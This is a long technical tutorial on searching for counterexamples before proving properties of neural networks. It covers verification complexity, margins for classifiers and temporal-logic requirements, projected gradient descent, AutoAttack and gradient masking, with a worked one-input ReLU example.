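# Searching for counterexamples first when verifying and training neural networks

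## Why a search for failures comes before a proof

Neural network verification checks whether a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some range, not only on the examples in a test set. A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic and returns another list of numbers. Training uses a finite collection of examples to set the constants in that arithmetic, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour on inputs between those examples. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) gives the familiar example of a panda photograph that a network labels as a gibbon after a tiny change to the image.

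A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of the system. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, then scores five possible advisories, including "clear of conflict" and a strong left turn. A network should never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Nobody can try every combination of five real numbers, so determining whether a network meets this requirement takes either a proof that covers all of them or one combination that violates it. Falsification-first workflows search for a violation and attempt the proof only if they find none.

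### Requirements, counterexamples and the programs that look for them

A requirement is a statement that must hold for every input in a stated set, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable. Whether it holds depends on the set as much as on the network. Anderson and colleagues describe a toy network with one input that puts every point between −1 and 1 in class 1. If the range extends to 2, the requirement that every point be in class 1 fails, because at x = 2 the network gives class 0 a score of 8 and class 1 a score of 6. The point x = 2 is a counterexample, which is an allowed input on which the requirement fails when the real network is run.

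The size of the failure is also useful. A margin is a number that is positive when the requirement holds on an input and zero or negative when it fails. For a classifier, the margin is usually the score of the wanted class minus the highest score among the others, which gives 6 − 8 = −2 at the bad point above. With a margin F and a box B, the requirement becomes F(x) > 0 for all x in B, which is the form that *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts from.

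A falsifier, which machine-learning researchers usually call an attack, searches the box for a counterexample, often by following the slope of the margin downhill. If it finds one, the requirement is false. If it finds none, nothing follows. A verifier tries to prove the requirement for the whole box and answers "holds", "violated" or "unknown". (Much of the literature turns the question round and asks whether a bad input exists, so that "sat", for satisfiable, means violated and "unsat" means the requirement holds.)

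A verifier is sound if it never answers "holds" when a counterexample exists. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound, so a second property, completeness, also matters. A complete verifier settles every instance, given enough time. Katz and colleagues proved both properties for the rules of their Reluplex algorithm. Many faster verifiers are not complete. They compute guaranteed limits on the network's outputs from the limits on its inputs, and they answer "unknown" when the output limits are too loose to decide. Anderson and colleagues use "unsound" more loosely, applying it to attacks because attacks offer no certainty that a network is robust, even though an attack never answers "holds".

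### Evidence of a failure and evidence of its absence

If a program reports that an ACAS Xu network breaks a requirement and supplies the input, anyone can run those five numbers through the network and check the scores without trusting the program. A report that no such input exists can't be checked by running one input. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the proofs that one family of verifiers produces for networks of ReLU units. Each unit is either on, passing a positive number through unchanged, or off, replacing a negative number with zero. The verifier splits the problem into cases according to these states, and the proof is a tree of cases with an algebraic contradiction at the end of every branch. With n units, the tree can have as many as 2ⁿ ends. Isac and colleagues cut average proof size by 37% to 82%, depending on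 the benchmark, by removing unneeded steps, but the worst case is still exponential. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that when two tools disagree in the field's annual contest, the one that reports a violation must supply an input for the organisers to run. A tool that answers "holds" doesn't have to supply any evidence yet, though compulsory proofs are a longer-term goal.

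Complexity theory gives one reason to search for failures before attempting a proof. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard question is at least as hard as every question in the class. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has a bad input is both in NP and NP-hard. They encoded 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list has at least one true term out of three. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if any of the three terms is true and 0 if none is, so a network that adds up n such clauses outputs n exactly when the chosen values satisfy them all. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in the argument and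 showed that a single hidden layer is enough for hardness. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, showed that layers only four units wide are also enough. Counterexamples can therefore be hard to find, since a method that reliably found every existing one in reasonable time would also answer the NP-hard question. Once found, though, a counterexample is short evidence that can be checked quickly. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) states that such evidence that a logical formula has no solution exists in general only if NP equals coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence. Nobody has shown that the two classes are equal. Because ReLU networks can encode such formulas, nobody knows of generally short evidence that a network has no counterexample either.

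### Four uses of a counterexample

Engineers use counterexamples for four purposes, usually in this order: to avoid attempting a long proof of a false property, to find failures in simulation, to refine an abstraction, and to repair a model by training.

Stopping early can save a lot of work, and the 2026 contest results give a measure of how much. One entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately simple baseline. It runs a standard gradient attack, then tries once to find a proof by computing output limits, without splitting into cases. It ran on a machine without a graphics processor, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. The table compares the two, using counts from Ladner and colleagues.

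| Benchmark | Violations found: SuperSimple / winner | Requirements proved: SuperSimple / winner |
|---|---|---|
| CORA (image classifiers) | 126 / 127 | 21 / 25 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 33 / 33 | 0 / 127 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 11 / 11 | 0 / 27 |
| ACAS Xu | 38 / 47 | 54 / 139 |
| Whole regular track | 1,007 / 1,182 | 544 / 1,982 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as the winner and proved 27% as many requirements. The bottom row understates its performance somewhat, because the contest's statistics credit it with 17 benchmarks and the winner with 24, but the rows for single benchmarks also show it doing much better at finding violations than at proving requirements. It proves fewer requirements partly because it omits the case-splitting that hard proofs need. On ACAS Xu, the quick attack missed nine of the 47 violations, so it can save a verifier much of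 its work but can't replace it. That work can take a long time. In preparing the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, its proposer gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions, and 2,994 of them still timed out.

Simulation is used when the network is a controller, which repeatedly reads the state of a system and acts on it. A counterexample is then a starting state, or a pattern of disturbances, that eventually leads the simulated system to do something forbidden. Anyone can check it by replaying one run of the simulator, because a failing run is finite, however long. Proving that no counterexample exists is harder than for a single pass through a network. Bournez and colleagues studied systems in which the output of a width-4 ReLU network repeatedly becomes its next input. If the number of steps has no limit, the question of whether such a system can ever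 enter a forbidden region is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every case correctly.

Abstraction can reduce the computation a proof needs. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) replace a network with a smaller one that allows everything the original can do and possibly more. If the smaller network has no bad output, neither does the original. If it has one, the failure may come only from the simplification. A failure that disappears when engineers run the same input on the original is called a spurious counterexample, and they respond by making the smaller network more precise.

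A real failure calls for a change to the model. In adversarial training, developers train a network on the worst inputs that an attack finds against its current weights. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a learner proposes a solution, a checker returns an input on which the solution fails, and the learner tries again. Li and colleagues describe this loop for training a controller together with a certificate function. If the certificate function meets certain conditions at every state, the system is stable or safe. A common example is a Lyapunov function, whose value must fall at every step until the system reaches its resting point.

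### Origins in testing and model checking

Programmers dealt with this imbalance long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. One answer was model checking, which explores every state that a finite system can reach and checks the specification in each. This can show the absence of bugs, but the number of states tends to explode as systems grow.

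In 1999 Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu proposed bounded model checking as a compromise. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes it as useful for detecting errors but incomplete in general. *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025) describes the current procedure. The tool first uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for solutions to logical formulas, to check whether any starting state breaks the safety property. If none does, the tool writes a formula to check whether the system can reach a bad state in k steps, starting with k = 1. A solution is a complete failing run of length k. If there is no solution, the tool increases k by one and reuses information from the solver's earlier searches.

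The method caught on in industry because, according to *Applying Formal Methods to Networking* (2013), practitioners often care more about finding bugs early than about proving a design correct. In a vehicle-control case described in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020), exhaustive checking was too slow for the team, even after various optimisations. With a limit of 70 steps, checking each specification took less than 15 minutes, but a clean result covered only those 70 steps. The tool in *FuSeBMC v4* (2022) combines the method with fuzzing, a software testing technique that runs a program on many generated inputs.

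Neural network verifiers can also search for failures before attempting a proof, but an unsuccessful search may not rule failures out. If a SAT solver finds no failing run of 70 steps, the model has none of that length, whereas a gradient attack may miss a failure in the box of inputs it searches. Charon, an early tool by Anderson and colleagues, deals with this by attempting a proof when the attack finds nothing. If the proof fails too, it cuts the box in two and starts again on each half. In their tests, Charon solved many more problems than Reluplex, but the improvement can't all be attributed to the order of the steps, because Charon also learns from data which kind of proof to try and where to cut.

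### A running example

The following network is small enough to work through by hand. Write R(z) = max(0, z) for a ReLU unit and let the single input x range over the box [0, 4]. The margin is

g(x) = 2 − R(x) + 2R(x − 1.5) − 6R(x − 3) + 10R(x − 3.5),

and the requirement is that g stay positive on the whole box. The four units switch on one after another as x grows, at 0, 1.5, 3 and 3.5, and between those points g is a straight line.

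| x | g(x) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2 |

The requirement fails at x = 3.5. Between 3 and 3.5, the first three units are on and the fourth is off, so g(x) = 17 − 5x, which reaches zero at 3.4. Between 3.5 and 4, all four are on and g(x) = 5x − 18, which returns to zero at 3.6. A margin of zero counts as a failure, so the requirement fails exactly on the interval [3.4, 3.6], which has length 0.2 and makes up 5% of the box.

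For this network, the table is already a complete verification, because a function made of straight pieces takes its lowest value at the end of some piece, and the table lists all the ends. This works because the network has one input and its function has only four pieces. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, whose on/off states could in principle combine in as many as 2³⁰⁰ ways.

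A repaired version changes two coefficients, from −6 to −4 and from +10 to +6:

h(x) = 2 − R(x) + 2R(x − 1.5) − 4R(x − 3) + 6R(x − 3.5).

Its values at the same five points are 2, 0.5, 2, 0.5 and 2. The minimum over the box is 0.5, at both 1.5 and 3.5, so the requirement holds. The two versions agree everywhere from 0 to 3 and at 4, so a tester who tried only the whole numbers from 0 to 4 would get 2, 1, 1, 2 and 2 from both and could not tell the failing network from the safe one.

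## Turning the requirement into a number to minimise

In the running example, the margin was already given as a formula. In practice, an engineer starts from a sentence, such as "the drone never turns sharply when the way ahead is clear", and has to build the margin from it. The sign of the margin must agree with the requirement, and its size should shrink as an input gets closer to failing, because otherwise it can't guide the search. The size is usually harder to get right than the sign, which simple rules can determine.

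### Classifiers

A classifier's margin is usually computed from logits, the raw numbers that the last layer produces. If the correct class scores 4.1 and the other two score 3.8 and −1.0, the correct class leads them by 0.3 and 5.1. The margin is the smaller lead, 0.3, because the correct class has to score higher than every other class.

Most classifiers convert their logits into probabilities, but the difference between probabilities makes a poor margin. With two classes whose logits differ by d, the probabilities differ by tanh(d/2). An input that reduces d from 20 to 15 has gone a quarter of the way to a failure, yet the difference between the probabilities changes by less than one part in a million.

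### Rules about inputs and outputs

Other requirements combine several inequalities. If a and b are the margins of statements A and B, then "A and B" has the margin min(a, b), "A or B" has max(a, b), and "not A" has −a. "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so its margin is max(−a, b). In an example from Li and colleagues, a system must satisfy s(x) ≤ 0 whenever the state x lies within distance 1 of the origin, so the margin is max(‖x‖ − 1, −s(x)). A state with s(x) = 0 meets the requirement but can have a margin of zero, which counts as a failure under the convention used here.

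Standard attack programs don't accept rules like this. They expect a classifier and try to change its answer. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, showed how to convert one kind of problem into the other, and built a tool called DNNF that does it automatically. Their example is DroNet, a network that reads a 200 × 200 greyscale image and returns a steering angle S for a drone and a probability P of collision. The rule is that if P is at most 0.1, S must lie between −5 and 5 degrees. The conversion has four steps:

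1. Negate the rule and split the result at every "or". DroNet fails if P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5, or if P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5. Each case becomes a separate problem.
2. Write each case as a list of linear inequalities of the form "expression ≤ constant". A strict inequality such as S > 5 becomes −S ≤ c, where c is the largest number below −5 that the computer can represent.
3. Add a layer in front of the network that stretches the range from 0 to 1 to the allowed range of each input. Also carry the inputs past the network to its end, so that the rule can refer to them.
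4. Add two layers behind the network. The first has one ReLU unit per inequality, which outputs the amount by which that inequality fails, or zero if it holds. The second produces two scores: the sum of those amounts, and a constant zero.

The result is a classifier with two classes. As long as the sum is positive, the first class has the higher score and the input is harmless. The sum reaches zero only when every inequality in the bad case holds, so an attack that stops the first class from scoring higher has found an input that breaks the original rule. With P = 0.05 and S = 3, the case S > 5 gives scores of 2 and 0 (ignoring the small adjustment in step 2). With S = 7, both scores are 0 and the drone is turning too sharply.

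Unlike the margin that the min and max rules would give, this sum never goes below zero, so it doesn't measure how bad a failure is. But every inequality that still fails contributes to the sum, whereas a maximum depends only on its largest term.

The conversion only works for requirements made of linear inequalities, but this is a mild restriction. Shriver and colleagues found that they could express all the requirements in 16 of 17 benchmark sets this way, and the exception was a cruise-control requirement about behaviour over time. The conversion also let attacks search for violations in networks that the verifiers couldn't handle. None of the verifiers they tried supported the structure of DroNet, which has more than 475,000 neurons, but two of the attacks found violations of all ten DroNet requirements. On 100 questions about networks that steer cars, the attacks found 82 violations,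 including all 33 that the verifiers found.

DNNF later entered the contest described in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). There, its team pointed to rules that compare an output with an input, such as y > x. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applies DNNF to a network trained to imitate a physical system. The same conversion can also prepare problems for verifiers, as DNNV's *Property Reduction* explains.

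### Rules about behaviour over time

A controller's requirements usually concern a whole run, for example that a car never exceeds some speed in its first 20 seconds. Engineers write them in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time windows to ordinary logic. A signal is a quantity that varies over time, such as road speed. In STL, "always" means a statement holds at every moment in the window, and "eventually" means it holds for at least one moment in the window.

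*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gives formulas in a closely related logic a numerical margin instead of a verdict of true or false. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) restates the method for STL. "Always" works like an "and" over every moment in the window, so its margin is the lowest value in that window. "Eventually" works like an "or", so its margin is the highest. If speed must always stay below 120, a run that peaks at 100 has a margin of 20 and one that peaks at 118 has a margin of 2. Both pass, but a search can use the margins to identify the second run as closer to failing.

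The number also measures how much a run can be disturbed and still meet the requirement. Fainekos and Pappas proved that if a signal satisfies a formula with margin ε, every signal that stays within ε of it satisfies the formula too. Their example is two signals that obey the rule "after a drop below −10, rise above 10 within 2 time units". One obeys it so narrowly that a little noise is enough to make it break the rule.

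A requirement known as AT6a shows all of these rules at work. It belongs to a standard model of a car with automatic transmission, whose inputs are the throttle and the brake. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, the results of a yearly contest for falsifiers, write it as

(always[0,30] ω < 3000) → (always[0,4] v < 35),

where ω is engine speed in revolutions per minute and v is road speed. In words, if engine speed stays below 3000 for 30 seconds, road speed stays below 35 for the first 4.

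The "if" part has the margin 3000 minus the peak engine speed, and the "then" part has 35 minus the peak road speed in the first 4 seconds. The implication flips the sign of the first and takes the maximum:

margin = max(peak ω − 3000, 35 − peak v).

If a run's peaks are 3400 and 60, its score is max(400, −25) = 400, so it passes. If the peaks are 2950 and 40, the score is max(−50, −5) = −5, so the run is a counterexample.

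### When one signal hides another

The score of 400 is correct but unhelpful. A run with the same engine speed and a peak road speed of 20 also scores 400, although the faster run already meets half of the conditions for a failure. Engine speed varies by thousands and road speed by tens, so road speed has no effect on the margin until the engine's peak falls close to 3000. Until then, the search can reduce the margin only by slowing the engine, which may well slow the car too and take it further from a failure.

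Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. They point out that measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour makes it worse, because the 400 above would become 24,000 without any change to the car. Replacing the maximum and minimum with other fixed operations, such as sums and products, doesn't solve the problem.

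When a requirement joins two conditions with "and", a signal measured on a small scale can hide one measured on a large scale. Suppose the gear must stay below 6 and road speed below 120. The transmission has only four gears, so a run that reaches top gear has a gear margin of 2. The combined margin is the smaller of the two margins, so it is 2 whether road speed peaks at 60 or at 110, and it gives the search no information about speed until the car passes 118.

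Zhang and colleagues responded by keeping the two numbers separate. Their method works on one part of the rule at a time, trying both and returning more often to the one whose margin the search has lowered further, relative to that margin's own scale. Changing the units made almost no difference in their experiments. The method covers only rules with a single "always" around one "and" or one "or", which excludes AT6a.

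ForeSee, one of the falsifiers that Khandait and colleagues describe, handles more complicated formulas with a measure called QB-Robustness, which keeps the margin for one part of the formula and reduces the other parts to true or false. In an "or", if any of the other parts is true, the whole formula holds and the value is +∞. If they are all false, the value is the margin that ForeSee kept. The table applies this to AT6a, which is an "or" between "engine speed reaches 3000" and "road speed stays below 35".

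| Peak engine speed | Peak road speed | Ordinary margin | Keeping engine speed | Keeping road speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3400 | 20 | 400 | +∞ | +∞ |
| 3400 | 60 | 400 | 400 | +∞ |
| 2950 | 20 | 15 | +∞ | 15 |
| 2950 | 40 | −5 | −50 | −5 |

All three measures agree on which run fails, but they guide the search differently. If ForeSee keeps engine speed, the first two runs get different scores, so it can continue from the fast one and try to lower its engine speed. If ForeSee keeps road speed, both runs score +∞, and the search has no guidance until it finds a run where the engine stays below 3000.

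The better choice isn't known in advance, so ForeSee treats the formula as a tree, runs short searches with different choices, and spends more time on those where the value is falling. This extra work is wasted when every part of the formula is equally hard to violate.

### Flat margins

A margin can be flat even when it involves only one signal. Another transmission rule requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Gears change in whole steps, so a small change to the throttle usually leaves the margin unchanged.

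The falsifier ATheNA deals with this by combining the automatic margin with a score that engineers write by hand, weighted by how much they trust each. For the rules about first and fourth gear, its developers gave the automatic margin a weight of zero. The handwritten score for first gear steers the search towards 35%, 0% and 50% for the first three throttle settings, and towards hard braking. The developers arrived at these scores by reverse-engineering the model, which takes knowledge that a general-purpose falsifier doesn't have. Such a score only guides the search, and the original formula must still be used to check whether a run fails.

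The margin can also fail to reflect timing. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that must become positive at some moment in a window. One is positive for much of the window, another spikes briefly, and the third rises just before the deadline. All three have the same margin because they reach the same height, even though a slight delay would make the last one fail. Donzé and Maler therefore add a second measure of how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes.

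### The wrong inputs

A search can also succeed on inputs that don't matter. The transmission benchmark allows full throttle and full braking at the same time, so a failing run may depend on something that few drivers would do. The DroNet rule covers every possible 200 × 200 image, nearly all of which look like random noise rather than anything a drone's camera would record. Failures on such inputs are valid counterexamples to the requirement as written, but we may learn little from them about the system in use. In *Breakthroughs in DNN Verification*, Elbaum describes work on fitting verification to the distribution of inputs so that the counterexamples are more relevant.

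An implication can restrict a requirement to the inputs that matter when those inputs don't form a box. Li and colleagues discuss Lyapunov functions whose value V often needs to decrease only where it is at most some limit ρ, but their verifier accepts only boxes. A requirement that V decrease everywhere in the surrounding box is likely to fail even when the controller is stable. They therefore check "if V(x) ≤ ρ, then V decreases", with the margin max(V(x) − ρ, V(x) − V(x′)), where x′ is the next state. The resting point needs a small tolerance because V can't decrease further there.

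### Formulas that don't mean what their author meant

AT6a looks like a rule that a car with a slow-turning engine shouldn't pick up speed too quickly, but a run can break that rule and still pass. Suppose the car reaches 60 within 4 seconds while the engine stays under 3000, and the engine then touches 3100 at second 25. The margin is max(100, −25) = 100, so the run passes because of what the engine did 21 seconds after the car was going too fast. If the engineer cared only about the first 4 seconds, the window for engine speed is wrong, and a falsifier won't detect that mistake.

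Published benchmarks contain puzzles of this kind too. One example is CC4, a requirement for a line of five cars. At every moment up to second 65, a gap of at least 8 between the last two cars must begin within 30 seconds and then last for a set time. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2019), in *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report*, give that time as 20 seconds, so the formula extends to second 115, although the inputs cover only 100 seconds. In the 2026 report the time is 5 seconds and the formula ends at second 100. Results for one version don't carry over to the other, even though both are called CC4.

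Different tools can evaluate even a correct formula differently. The falsifier FalCAuN reads signals only at intervals and may miss what happens in between, and Khandait and colleagues report that the contest's validator couldn't confirm some of the failures it reported for this reason. Fainekos and Pappas show that sampling is safe when the samples are frequent enough for the formula's time windows and the margin is larger than the distance the signal can move between samples.

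## Attacking a network with gradient search

Once the margin is defined, an engineer can search the box for an input where it is zero or less. Neural networks suit this search because the software that trains them can also compute the margin's gradient, a list of slopes measuring how fast the margin rises or falls as each number in the input increases. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular attack, uses these slopes to move toward inputs with lower margins.

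### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed PGD as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. They wrote it as a way to increase a classifier's error. For a margin F, the same step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇F(xₜ))),

where ∇F is the gradient, α is the step size and Π is the projection onto the box. A full attack has five parts:

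1. Starting point. Choose a point in the box, usually at random.
2. Signed gradient step. Move every input by α in the direction that lowers the margin, which is up if its slope is negative and down if its slope is positive.
3. Projection. If an input has left its allowed range, move it back to the nearest limit.
4. Stopping test. Run the network at the new point. If the margin is zero or negative, stop and report the point. Otherwise go back to part 2, up to a set number of steps.
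5. Restart. If the steps run out, begin again from a new starting point.

A single large step gives a weaker attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

The running example has one input, which ranges from 0 to 4, and the network fails between 3.4 and 3.6. With α = 0.2, PGD starting at 3.1 finds a counterexample in two steps. The slope there is −5, so PGD increases x, first to 3.3, where the margin is 0.5, and then to 3.5, where the margin is −0.5. At 2.5 the slope is +1, so PGD starting there decreases x until it reaches 1.5. The margin is 0.5 at that point and rises on both sides, so the search moves back and forth around this local minimum until it runs out of steps, without finding a counterexample.

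The example also shows why PGD uses only the sign of the slope. If it multiplied α by the slope itself, the first step from 3.1 would be 1 instead of 0.2. The search would jump over the failure to 4.1, and the projection would bring it back to 4.

Every start between 3 and 4 leads to the failure, and every start below 3 leads to the dip. A random start therefore succeeds 25% of the time, and at least one of ten restarts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A random sample falls in the failing interval 5% of the time, so at least one of ten samples succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

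That comparison is biased towards PGD, because each restart runs the network several times. Ten restarts that try ten points each use as many network runs as 100 random samples, which would succeed more than 99% of the time. But random sampling does this well only because the example has a single input. Suppose a network has five inputs, each with its own copy of g, and fails only when all five copies are at or below zero. Suppose also that the search minimises the sum of the copies' positive values, as in DNNF's conversion. A random sample succeeds about once in 3 million (0.05⁵). A PGD start succeeds about once in 1,000 (0.25⁵), because each input moves towards its own failing interval and stays there once it arrives.

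Results from the 2026 verification contest fit this pattern. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, sampling evenly spread points and then refining the promising ones. SuperSimple uses PGD. Ladner and colleagues report that SobolBox found 42 violations on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, and SuperSimple found 38. On a sentence-classification benchmark with 30 inputs, SobolBox found 203 and SuperSimple found 662.

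### Step size and stopping

A step can be too long or too short. With α = 0.5, a search from 3.3 alternates between 3.8 and 3.3, jumping over the failure each time, and only one start in ten succeeds. With α = 0.01 and a limit of ten steps, the search can travel only 0.1, and again one start in ten succeeds.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size during the search. The first step is as wide as the region around the original image. At set checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent moves have helped, or if the best value has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far. In the example above, halving the step from 0.5 to 0.25 would take the search from 3.3 to a failure at 3.55. With the standard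 training loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six versions of ordinary PGD on 32 of 43 image classifiers.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the last point of the search even if that point was harmless and an earlier one was a failure. In the running example, a search that takes another step after reaching the failure at 3.5 lands at 3.3 or 3.7, depending on rounding. The margin is 0.5 at both, so the attack would report no failure. The fix is to check every point and keep the best.

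### What to minimise

Many attacks on classifiers try to raise the cross-entropy instead of using the margin. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When that probability is close enough to 1, the computer rounds the slopes to zero, and the search has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein tested a network that classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, but the same search with a different loss reduced it to 41.2%. The cross-entropy attack was weak because the network's logits were large. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't change any of the network's answers, but it made the cross-entropy attack much more effective.

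The margin between logits avoids most of this trouble. Croce and Hein divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the logits 4.1, 3.8 and −1.0, the ratio is 0.3/5.1, or about 0.06, and multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change it. Averaged over their models, the ratio did about as well as the plain margin, but its worst results were better. It needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on the two-class networks that DNNF builds.

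When a classifier has many classes, its margin depends only on the highest-scoring wrong class, which may not be the easiest one to raise above the correct class. A targeted attack picks one wrong class and tries to raise its score above that of the correct class, then does the same for others. On colour photographs, targeting the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn beat the untargeted attack on nearly every model that Croce and Hein tried.

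### How many restarts

To test how much restarts help, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The searches ended at many points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

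This has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network. They reported about 47% accuracy under attack, and Croce and Hein's stronger collection of attacks reduced it to 44%. It is still only an observation about particular networks, and the search could miss a small, isolated failure no matter how many times it is restarted.

Restarts also now take little extra time, because a graphics processor can run many at once. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which the program launches 128 more searches in parallel if a first ten-step attack fails. Some start from random points, and others start where the inputs are all at their lower limits or all at their upper limits.

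### Combining attacks

Different attacks fail on different networks, so Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Targeted Auto-PGD with the ratio of logit gaps.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of the image, keeps those that help and never uses gradients.

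An image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds. The user has no settings to tune, which removes one common source of weak tests.

The results show why one attack isn't enough. On the model where it did worst, the targeted version of Auto-PGD left accuracy less than 12 percentage points higher than the best attack did. The largest gaps for the others were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Square Attack was usually the weakest on photographs, but it matched or beat the other three on all nine MNIST models. In the main test, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for 48 of the 49 non-random models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark.

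### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network has counterexamples but following its gradients doesn't lead to them. This can happen by accident. If we cap the running example's margin at 0.1, so that the network returns the smaller of g(x) and 0.1, the margin becomes flat everywhere except between 3.38 and 3.62. PGD can't move from a flat spot, so the share of starts that succeed drops from 25% to 6%, barely better than random guessing. The attack makes the capped network look safer than the original, even though both fail on exactly the same inputs.

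In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found three common reasons why gradient search can fail on networks designed to resist attack. Some networks include an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding. Others change their inputs at random, so the slope differs from one run to the next. In others, a very long chain of computations makes the slopes vanish or explode. Seven of the nine defences they studied had one of these problems.

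They also list five signs of masking. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) checks one network for all five and finds none, so its results show what a working attack looks like. The percentages are the network's accuracy under attack, so a lower percentage means a stronger attack.

| Check | Sign of masking | Result for this network |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one step with many | One step does better | 76.8% after 1 step, 44.8% after 40 |
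| Try failures found on another network | They do better than the network's own gradients | 70.1% against 44.8% |
| Allow very large changes to the image | Some images still resist | 0% |
| Sample at random where PGD failed | Sampling finds a failure | None in 100,000 points per image |
| Double the allowed change three times | Success barely rises | 44.8%, 26.6%, 14.7%, 8.1% |

An attack with more information, more steps or a larger region to search should do at least as well as one with less, so if it does worse, something is wrong with the attack. Random sampling is a useful comparison for networks with many inputs, since it should almost never succeed where a working gradient search fails. The comparison is less useful for a network with one or two inputs, where sampling does well anyway.

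One of Croce and Hein's models shows the fourth sign. It classified 79.3% of unaltered images correctly. The best gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 32.3%, and FAB had no effect. Square Attack, a random search, reduced accuracy to 20.4%.

The signs can also be faint. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), FGSM left a network with 14.0% accuracy when it used the network's own gradients and 13.2% when it used those of a similar network. A gap that small wouldn't prove much by itself, but the sizes of the gradients are better evidence. They were about 2.07 on images where the attack succeeded and 0.03 where it failed.

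Pintor and colleagues turned several such checks into automatic tests. One looks for gradients that are exactly zero. Another samples 100 points very close to the input and raises a warning if the loss changes by 10% or more on average. A third raises a warning if the best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps, which means the search stopped too early.

Engineers can often repair the attack once they know the cause. For an operation with no useful slope, Athalye and colleagues run the real network forwards but compute the slopes from a smooth substitute. In the capped example, taking the slopes from g while still testing each point on the capped network brings the success rate back to 25%. For a network with random behaviour, they average the slopes over many runs.

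### Searching the on/off states

Even a working gradient search can settle in a dip that isn't a counterexample. In a ReLU network, the margin is a straight-line function of the inputs once every unit's state, on or off, is fixed, so we can search through combinations of states instead of points in the box. In the running example, only four of the 16 combinations can occur, one for each straight piece of g. On the piece between 3 and 3.5, the lowest margin is −0.5, at x = 3.5. The dip at 1.5 belongs to other combinations, so the search can't get stuck there.

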